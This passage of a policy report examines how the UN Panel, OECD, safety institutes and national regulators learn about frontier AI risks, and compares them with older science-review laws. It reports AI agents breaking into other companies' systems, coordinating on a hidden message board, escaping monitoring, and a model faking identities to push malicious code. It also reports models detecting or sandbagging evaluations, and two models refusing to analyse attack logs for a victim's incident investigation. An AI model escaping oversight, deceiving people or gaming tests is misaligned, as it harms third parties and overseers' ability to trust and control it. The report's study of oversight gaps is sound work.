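The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and covers a narrower subject. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit supported a shared report on the state of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for an international AI summit. No treaty or UN resolution requires further editions.

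Independent researchers write the report and have the final say over its contents. The international advisory panel comments on drafts but cannot veto findings. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, which gives the writers good technical support but makes the series depend on one government's continued interest.

The International AI Safety Report added short updates because a yearly edition had proved too slow. The October 2025 update covered capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. Like the UN Panel's briefs, the updates made it possible to revise a finding without rewriting the whole report.

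The International AI Safety Report covers the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them. The UN Panel covers a much wider range of subjects, including crop forecasts, teaching and the survival of small languages as well as dangerous capabilities, so the Safety Report is more useful to an official who has to design tests for a frontier model. But the Panel answers to nearly every government in the world and must present its findings to them in person, so its report probably has more authority in a country that did not attend the Bletchley summit.

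Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel. This overlap makes the groups less likely to duplicate work or contradict each other by accident, but governments should not count their agreement as several independent opinions. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report for some of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A mistake in the Safety Report could easily reappear in the UN's report with the apparent support of 40 more experts.

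### The OECD's company reports and incident monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gets some of its information directly from companies. In 2023 the G7 group of large economies agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. The G7 then asked the OECD to find out how companies were applying the code. Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in a standard questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

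Twenty organisations had reported when the OECD analysed the first round in September 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and much smaller firms that build nothing close to the frontier. The standard questions make companies easier to compare than their own safety publications do. However, the OECD has no power to check the answers against internal documents, and a company that never replies faces no penalty. By contrast, the EU's AI Office sent compulsory questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026.

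The G7 updated the questionnaire in May 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version draws on more data sources, but the leaders' statements from the G7 summit a month later did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The omission is a bad sign, because a voluntary scheme depends on leaders' attention.

The OECD also tracks harm through its AI Incidents Monitor, which uses automated tools to collect cases from news reports around the world. This is cheap and covers countries that have no reporting law, but it misses incidents that journalists have not reported, such as an AI system's escape if the laboratory keeps it quiet. A rise in recorded cases may also reflect greater press interest in AI rather than more harm.

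The OECD's common format for incident reports may turn out to be more valuable. It lists 29 pieces of information that a report can contain, seven of them mandatory. If California, the EU and Japan all used it, they could add up their cases and compare them, but the OECD cannot make them adopt it. Experts at the July discussion worried that differing methods would make such comparisons meaningless, and noted that California and New York have already coordinated their definitions of an incident.

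### The network of institutes

National AI safety institutes have the skills that the other bodies lack. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

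The network is not an international organisation in the usual sense, because it has no treaty and its members answer only to their own governments. It also has no duty to publish anything by a set date. It mainly produces joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare their results.

In their first test, in 2024, the institutes examined a Meta model with publicly available files for its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They learned that small differences in method could change the scores, so two institutes that test the same model in good faith may reach different conclusions, much as the researchers in Fudan and Shanghai did about self-copying.

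In 2025, testers examined whether the safeguards of two models held up in ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, so a government that relied on English-language results could overestimate how safe a chatbot was for its own citizens. The testers also found that they could not rely on another AI model alone to assess the responses, because its assessments sometimes differed from those of human reviewers.

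A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Its main purpose was to learn how to run such tests. Test settings, such as how many attempts an agent got or how much text it could produce, affected its results.

Regulators can learn more from these results about testing than about the latest models, and those lessons are still useful before anyone writes a test score into law. But the first two exercises used models whose files the institutes could download, so they don't show whether the network could get access to a model its developer wanted to keep private.

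### Can any of them inspect a model?

| Body | Who gave it the task | What it produces, and when | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | A report every year; briefs when it sees a need | Declarations of interest from its own members |
| Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | A meeting of up to two days every year, and a summary | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit | About one edition a year so far, with shorter updates | Nothing |
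| OECD | Its member states and the G7 | Companies' answers; a running record of incidents | Nothing from companies |
| Network of institutes | Its members' governments | Joint tests, with no fixed dates | Nothing of its own |

These bodies do more than summarise. The institutes' joint tests produced new measurements, and the OECD's questionnaire has led companies to describe their practices in a comparable form. But both depend on consent, or on models that anyone can download.

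Suppose a company discovers in internal tests that its newest model hides some of its abilities from evaluators. If the company tells nobody, the UN Panel and the writers of the Safety Report will have nothing to cite, and there will be no news article for the OECD's monitor to record. The company can also omit the discovery from its answers to the questionnaire. A national institute with an agreement to test the model might notice the problem, but it would not have to tell the rest of the network.

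States could give a shared body stronger powers, as the EU's member states have done with the AI Office, which can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. They could do this because they already shared courts and a market from which to exclude a company. The UN has neither, and a UN inspectorate would need the consent of the United States, which voted against even a panel that reviews published research.

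Sharing what governments already know would require much less. Britain's institute tests models before release, American officials run classified tests, and the AI Office now holds answers from dozens of companies. Neither Resolution 79/325 nor the Council of Europe's convention requires states to pass such findings to the Panel, even in summary. Under the convention, parties report only on their own measures. The Panel may therefore write about a model's risks without the results of tests that one of its member governments ran months earlier.

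## How do public bodies learn what AI can do, and how late?

The UN Panel has to work from what others publish, but national authorities can also test models, require developers to file reports, question outside evaluators and employees, or count the chips in a data centre. In 2026, though, they often got this information weeks or months late, and officials sometimes seem to have learned of serious events from public blog posts.

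### Tests that governments run themselves

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's description. Britain's AI Security Institute does this on the largest scale, and the UK government has said that the Institute's trends report will come out regularly. The US Commerce Department's testing centre had released more than 40 evaluations before administration officials told it to stop publishing them in June, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Companies still submit models to the centre, but state legislators and foreign regulators can no longer read most of the results.

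Tests can also turn out to be too easy. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without writing harder tasks. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, including some from Anthropic. A government laboratory with the same tasks would have faced the same problem.

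A more awkward problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose testers give such a model 1,000 chances to sabotage its operator's work, and it never does. If suspecting a test doesn't change its behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it would sabotage fewer than about 0.3% of similar tasks (a rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of trials). But if they trust only the 40 trials in which the model showed no suspicion, the limit rises to about 7.5%, which is 25 times higher.

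This is a pessimistic count, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave exactly as it would anywhere else. But a model might also suspect a test without showing it, so even the 40 trials may not be reliable. Suspicion matters less when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill, whether or not it suspected a test. Officials can therefore rely on alarming results much more than on reassuring ones, but a decision to allow a release usually depends on the reassuring ones.

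AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If audits become less reliable, officials will have to depend more on monitoring and investigation, and companies control most of the records needed for both.

### What companies file

California is probably the best place to see how compulsory reporting works. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, tells developers on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page to file incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidentially.

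The public can't check what the state does with these filings, because the law exempts them from California's public records act (CounselStack). There are good reasons for the exemption, since a filing might describe a weakness that hasn't been fixed, but it also means the public can't see whether anyone enforces the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

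A report can also be timely but poorly argued. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's staff specialise in this question, and an emergency office that received only a short summary would be much less likely to notice such flaws.

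Companies also volunteer some figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also gives Anthropic's own numbers for each, which no test of a released product would reveal. But Anthropic chose the definitions, and it can change them or stop publishing.

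### The shrinking reach of a fixed threshold

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant for. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. For a model that takes 10^26 operations today:

- after one year, an equally capable model takes 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations
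- after two years, it takes 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24
- it falls below 10^25 after log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

California's first review of the definitions in SB 53 is due about 15 months after the governor signed the law. On this estimate, developers will by then need only about a tenth of the threshold computing power to match the models the law originally aimed at. The estimate is uncertain, because Barnett cites a range in which the computing power needed falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold drop would take from just under 7 months to about 25.

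Evidence from inside a developer suggests that the problem already exists. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used "considerably less". The largest models could still be above that threshold, as one commenter pointed out in reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. SB 53 could then cover Anthropic as a company while many of its capable models fell outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

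Developers usually keep the amount of compute used to train their models secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders had generally overestimated it, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose remarks are reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An authority that relied on public estimates could therefore have believed that its compute threshold covered models that were in fact below it.

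McCandlish says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish adds that Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the advice more credible, although a company with a large compliance staff can handle new rules more easily than a small company can.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would restore its original reach, but only for about 15 months on the sixfold estimate. Repeated cuts would also bring in models that nobody worries about. The most efficient methods are often secret, so a developer without them might use 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model while a leading laboratory uses the same number to train a dangerous one. A fixed threshold works best as a first filter, if an authority can also designate models by ability, as the European Commission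 can. The authority also needs developers' actual training figures, or it can't tell which models the filter has missed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits partly using *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. If a developer improved only the second stage, its model could become much better at hacking without any change in its pretraining loss.

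### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators usually see a model briefly and on the developer's terms. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved it. METR (2026) relied even more on Anthropic to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, working mainly from the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and background information on earlier models. It ran only a few tests of its own.

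METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

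METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

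METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". News reports included little of this. On the same day, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. An official who read only the opening of that report would have missed the limit to well-specified tasks.

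Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.

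This seems a reasonable condition for a company to set if publication really would help competitors, but an authority should not have to accept the same terms as the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Congress could read it in private, so competitors would learn nothing. Mowshowitz also points out that, judging by the public models alone, the rate of progress may have hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included, so a government could have tested every released model well and still missed it.

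METR's independence is limited too. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the talks that METR disclosed, and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Stein and colleagues describe the same dependence on goodwill in government agencies.

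METR gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, works with Britain's AI Security Institute, and belongs to both a consortium run by NIST and California's cybersecurity task force. If a developer cut off METR's access, all of these governments could know less about that developer.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, but again kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, and so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

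### Who was told about the summer incidents

The best-documented of the summer's incidents is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and people found out about it in this order:

- Weekend of 11 July: the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know, Fortune (2026) reports.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had already told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day without realising that its own agents had caused it.
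- 19 July: OpenAI identified an attack on one of its own internal systems and began to cancel affected credentials, as Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records.
- 20 July: OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public. It said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, KQED reports.
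- 23 July: Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* collected early reactions from governments and lawmakers.
- 28 July: news emerged that the agents had also entered Modal Labs, another technology company. OpenAI's updated account counted four accounts on four services and promised to notify the owners directly, according to Fortune (2026).
- 5 August: OpenAI explained at a security conference that the agents had coordinated on a hidden message board.
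- 10 August: a California official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state, Mission Local reports.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published a 91-page analysis.

Ten days passed before Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, according to Tom's Hardware, and for most of that time OpenAI did not know either. Reporting deadlines such as California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours normally start when a developer discovers an incident, so a stricter deadline would have saved about a day at most, while better monitoring inside OpenAI could have saved more than a week. The delay may have been much longer, since The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the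 attack.

In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood later found weaknesses in the system OpenAI had used until 21 July to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days of OpenAI. According to The Next Web, California's SB 53 required none of these disclosures. The reason is less clear. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law each define "critical safety incident" differently, and LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face breach qualified. The harm may have been too small, since a California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold. These explanations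 call for different amendments, so legislators need to know which is right before they change the law.

Hugging Face, as the victim, could report the attack but not explain it, because it had the logs from its own servers but none of OpenAI's records. It first tried to analyse the logs with two of Anthropic's models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used a Chinese model that anyone can download. An authority that plans to use commercial AI tools to investigate incidents should probably check beforehand that the tools will process attack data.

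Early reports also contained mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face's first notice covered only what the company knew on 16 July. A technical account on 27 July added the timeline and more about customers' content, and later edits corrected the stated length of the attack. On 30 July the company corrected its account of which outside parties were involved. A rule requiring only one report, within a fixed number of days, would have produced the least accurate version.

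The independent analysis had limits of its own. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and the researchers spent six days on its premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Investigators who want to know why agents misbehave need much more than this. METR's list, as The Decoder reports it, includes:

- running the models involved and reproducing the behaviour
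- reading complete transcripts
- interviewing staff
- searching the training data for similar incidents.

METR would also like a deeper investigation to include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. No public body appears to have had this kind of access to OpenAI's models that summer. The European Commission was still sending OpenAI written questions in November.

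British officials could examine one incident more directly because it happened during their own test. According to Anthropic, during an AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The Institute had its own records of the test, so it could investigate without first asking a company for them. It says its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

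### Warnings from employees

The main advantage of protecting whistleblowers is that employees can tell an authority what a company has left out of a report. SB 53 lets the state pass employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, although officials must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

Employees can only report what they know. If OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face attack while it was under way, nobody there could have warned California. Employees are more likely to help with slower problems, such as a risk assessment that managers have weakened or a safety test the company has skipped. Even then, one person may see only part of the evidence and misjudge it. An authority that receives a warning needs a way to check it, such as the power to demand the documents it mentions. Otherwise the authority will have to choose between the employee's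 word and the company's.

### Counting chips

Chips and data centres are easier to observe from outside than algorithms. Epoch AI, a non-profit, uses chip sales and performance data to estimate how much computing power exists and what it can do. Its *Data Insights* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A government that counted only raw computing power would have underestimated the growth in how much work agents could do.

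Inspectors also learn little about how a company uses its chips by counting them. According to METR, faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so an inspector who monitored only that growth would have noticed nothing unusual.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose filling this gap by having each company log every job its chips run, including the chip-hours, user, model and data. The company would classify the jobs and publish the share of its computing power that goes to improving capabilities. In their illustration, that share is 66% without any effort to slow down and 20% with one. They admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that tougher audits could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic already publishes figures on how it divides its computing power, but METR did not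 verify them, because Anthropic had dropped the planned check.

Better algorithms also make training runs harder for inspectors to detect, because the runs need fewer chips. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. In 100 days it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a training run of 10^26 needs about 29,000 chips. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, training a model of the same ability needs about 4,800 chips after one year and about 800 after two. Inspectors would find it hard to overlook 29,000 chips, but 800 could fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. backslashN raises this worry about international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Inspectors could still use chip counts to identify which companies can train the very largest models, and to detect a laboratory that combined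 the new methods with all its computing power.

### How old the information is

The table uses two rates of change to estimate how much AI changes between the reports or reviews that laws and mandates require. One is the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, and the other is the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every five months.

| Interval | Example | Operations needed at the end for what took 10^26 at the start | Growth in the length of hacking tasks |
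|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Developers' summaries of internal risks in California | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | California's review of its definitions; the UN Panel's report | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 times |
| 2 years | Threshold review in the July version of the FRONTIER Act | 2.8 × 10^24 | 28 times |
| 3 years | South Korea's national AI plan | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 150 times |
| 4 years | Reviews of the whole EU AI Act after 2029 | 7.7 × 10^22 | About 780 times |

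The figures for three and four years are too speculative to use as forecasts, because either rate could change before then. But even the one-year row shows a problem for annual reports. If officials stop collecting data three months before publication, the newest figures are three months old when the report appears and fifteen months old just before the next one. In fifteen months, the length of hacking tasks that models can handle would double three times, so a minister who consulted the old report would be reading about models that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as current models can.

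Officials could try to compensate by forecasting, but the record is discouraging. Even revenue, which they can follow without access to any model, has not grown at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in the first part of 2026.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. The public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

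Company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. They have an interest in making their products sound impressive, so a sensible official in early 2025 would have trusted the superforecasters more and planned for much weaker AI than arrived. The leaders also had information that others lacked, including the results of their unreleased models, so their accuracy does not mean governments should now believe whatever they predict. An authority with access to the same results could make its own forecast.

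## What makes a duty to follow the science work?

Governments had legal duties to keep up with science long before modern AI. Those on disease outbreaks, the ozone layer, chemical weapons and air pollution have been in force for roughly 20 to 50 years, long enough to compare what the law required with what governments did.

### Notifying outbreaks within a day

The International Health Regulations, administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), bind 196 countries. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026) explains that they apply to every WHO member that does not opt out. Each country must "develop, strengthen and maintain" the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. A country given extra time to do this must report its progress every year, according to the amended text in a Council of the EU document.

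When a possible outbreak appears, national officials should assess it within 48 hours. WHO's *Reporting events* lists the four questions they must answer:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, a national contact office writes the notification and gives its reasons, and the health department signs it off, all within those 24 hours.

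Countries were slow to build the capacity to do this. By 2014, two years after the main deadline, only 64 had told WHO that they had it, and 48 had not replied. Ebola spread through West Africa that year. According to the encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations*, seven major reviews of the response blamed poor compliance with the Regulations for much of the delay and agreed that countries' self-assessments were not reliable enough. Reporting has since become more common. WHO's *International health regulations* page states that every party has reported on its capacities at least once in nine years, although reports are due every year.

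Better scores did not guarantee a better response either. The Global Health Security Index, an outside assessment, gave countries an average of 40.2 out of 100 in 2019 and ranked the United States first with 83.5. A year later the United States had recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. The index mostly covered laboratories, plans and staff, and could not measure whether leaders would use them.

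The notification rule worked badly in early 2020. WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked China for information the next day. The Regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply, but China replied on 3 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee split on the question. Many governments then did little for most of February.

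It is hard to prove that a country has notified WHO late, because the 24 hours begin only when the country finishes its own assessment. Governments also have a reason to delay if they expect others to restrict travel and trade. WHO's power to use unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them did help, because it let WHO question China without waiting for China to notify it.

### Tightening the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

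The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under Article 6, the parties must assess the limits from 1990 "and at least every four years thereafter", in the text published as UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The treaty also provides a quick way to act on the result, in Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987):

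1. At least a year before each assessment, the parties convene panels of experts, who have a year to report.
2. Any party can propose a new limit on a substance the treaty already covers. The treaty's secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to agree. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the limit, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others voting.
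4. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

The original treaty required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. The parties tightened the limits in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed that developed countries would end almost all CFC production by 1996. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

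The quick procedure doesn't cover new substances. Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. To limit HFCs, the parties had to amend the treaty. Some countries first proposed this in 2009, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals* (2016) still compared four rival texts. The parties agreed on an amendment in October 2016, but it took effect only in 2019 and binds only countries that ratify it. Lawmakers writing AI rules could easily create the same problem if they let a regulator raise or lower a compute threshold but not replace it with another measure.

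The scientific reviews were only part of the reason for this success. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they found substitutes. A fund helped developing countries pay for the change, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also check compliance without anyone's permission by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists later used further measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

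### A science board for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the parties hold a special conference every five years to review how the treaty is working. The review must "take into account any relevant scientific and technological developments" (quoted in The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*). The treaty also requires the head of its implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to set up a scientific advisory board. The board's 25 members serve as independent experts.

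The board submits a report with recommendations before each review and forms temporary groups on narrower subjects between reviews (OPCW, 2018). It has delivered its reports on time. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) reached governments almost seven months before that year's conference, and the report of the same title (2023) came out about twelve weeks before the next one. But both conferences ended without an agreed final document because governments disagreed about the use of chemical weapons in Syria and other issues. The parties had no duty to adopt the board's recommendations.

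The board also missed one important danger, though it had little chance of assessing it. Former Soviet scientists had described a secret family of nerve agents called Novichoks, but before the 2013 review the board said it had too little information to comment on whether they existed or what they could do. In March 2018, attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. In November 2019, the parties added Novichoks to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals, the first change ever made to that list. The change took effect in June 2020.

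The list has a simplified procedure for changes, so this change was quick for a disarmament treaty, but it still came 27 months after the attack. The standing board met regularly and reported on time, but it could not assess a weapon whose makers had kept it secret.

### Air standards and the right to sue

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years and revise them where appropriate. EPA staff plan the review, summarise new research and estimate how much harm different pollution levels would do. An independent scientific committee advises on the work. The agency then proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final one. If it misses the deadline, anyone can give 60 days' notice and sue.

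Yeatman (2014) traces this design to a belief that industry had come to dominate regulators. Congress responded by giving agencies more detailed instructions, with deadlines, and by giving the public more ways to take part, including by suing over missed deadlines.

The EPA misses its deadlines very often. Yeatman, a critic of the agency, found that 196 of 200 rules it issued under three Clean Air Act programmes from 1993 onwards were late, by more than five years on average. The law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the agency was late with reviews of five of the six pollutants.

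| Pollutant | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 |

When someone sues the EPA over a late review, the agency usually can't deny the delay, so the two sides argue about how much more time it should get. In a case over carbon monoxide, the EPA had not finished a review since 1994. The court set a timetable, and in 2011 the agency completed the review and kept the limit it had set in 1971. A court order on particle pollution in the 1990s had a larger effect, because the review it forced led to the first national limits on fine particles in 1997. The Center for Biological Diversity (2022) and a second group sued over late reviews of standards that protect the environment. The EPA agreed to a deadline and issued its decision in December 2024,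 32 months after they sued.

Courts can work faster when the task is narrower. After tightening its limit on fine particles, or soot, in February 2024, the EPA had two years to decide which areas violated it. Environmental and health groups sued in April 2026, two months after that deadline, and won in July. The agency had asked for 18 months, but the court told it to finish in early 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*.

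In April, however, nobody was suing over the five late reviews. Jenner & Block explains that environmental groups feared what the current administration would decide if a court ordered the reviews. The right to sue therefore works only while someone outside the government wants the government in power to do the review. The scientific committee isn't fully protected either, since the administration dismissed all its members in January 2025.

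### What the successes share

The table compares the features that seem to have helped.

| Law | Interval | Scientific advice | Fastest way to change the rules | Who can object to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Regulations | 48 hours to assess, then 24 hours to notify | Expert committees that WHO convenes | Amendment | WHO can demand answers but cannot punish |
| Montreal Protocol | At least every four years | Panels that the parties convene | New limits on listed substances, binding after six months | Other parties, through a compliance committee |
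| Chemical Weapons Convention | Every five years | Standing board | Changes to the list of chemicals, in force after 180 days | Other parties |
| Clean Air Act | Every five years | Standing committee | New rule by the agency | Anyone, in court |

The Montreal Protocol has the best record, and it had all four features: reviews at fixed intervals, independent scientists, a quick way to change the rules and someone able to complain. But the Clean Air Act also has all four, with a stronger right to complain, and its reviews are usually late. Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, particularly since the Protocol also had cheap substitutes and a fund to pay for them.

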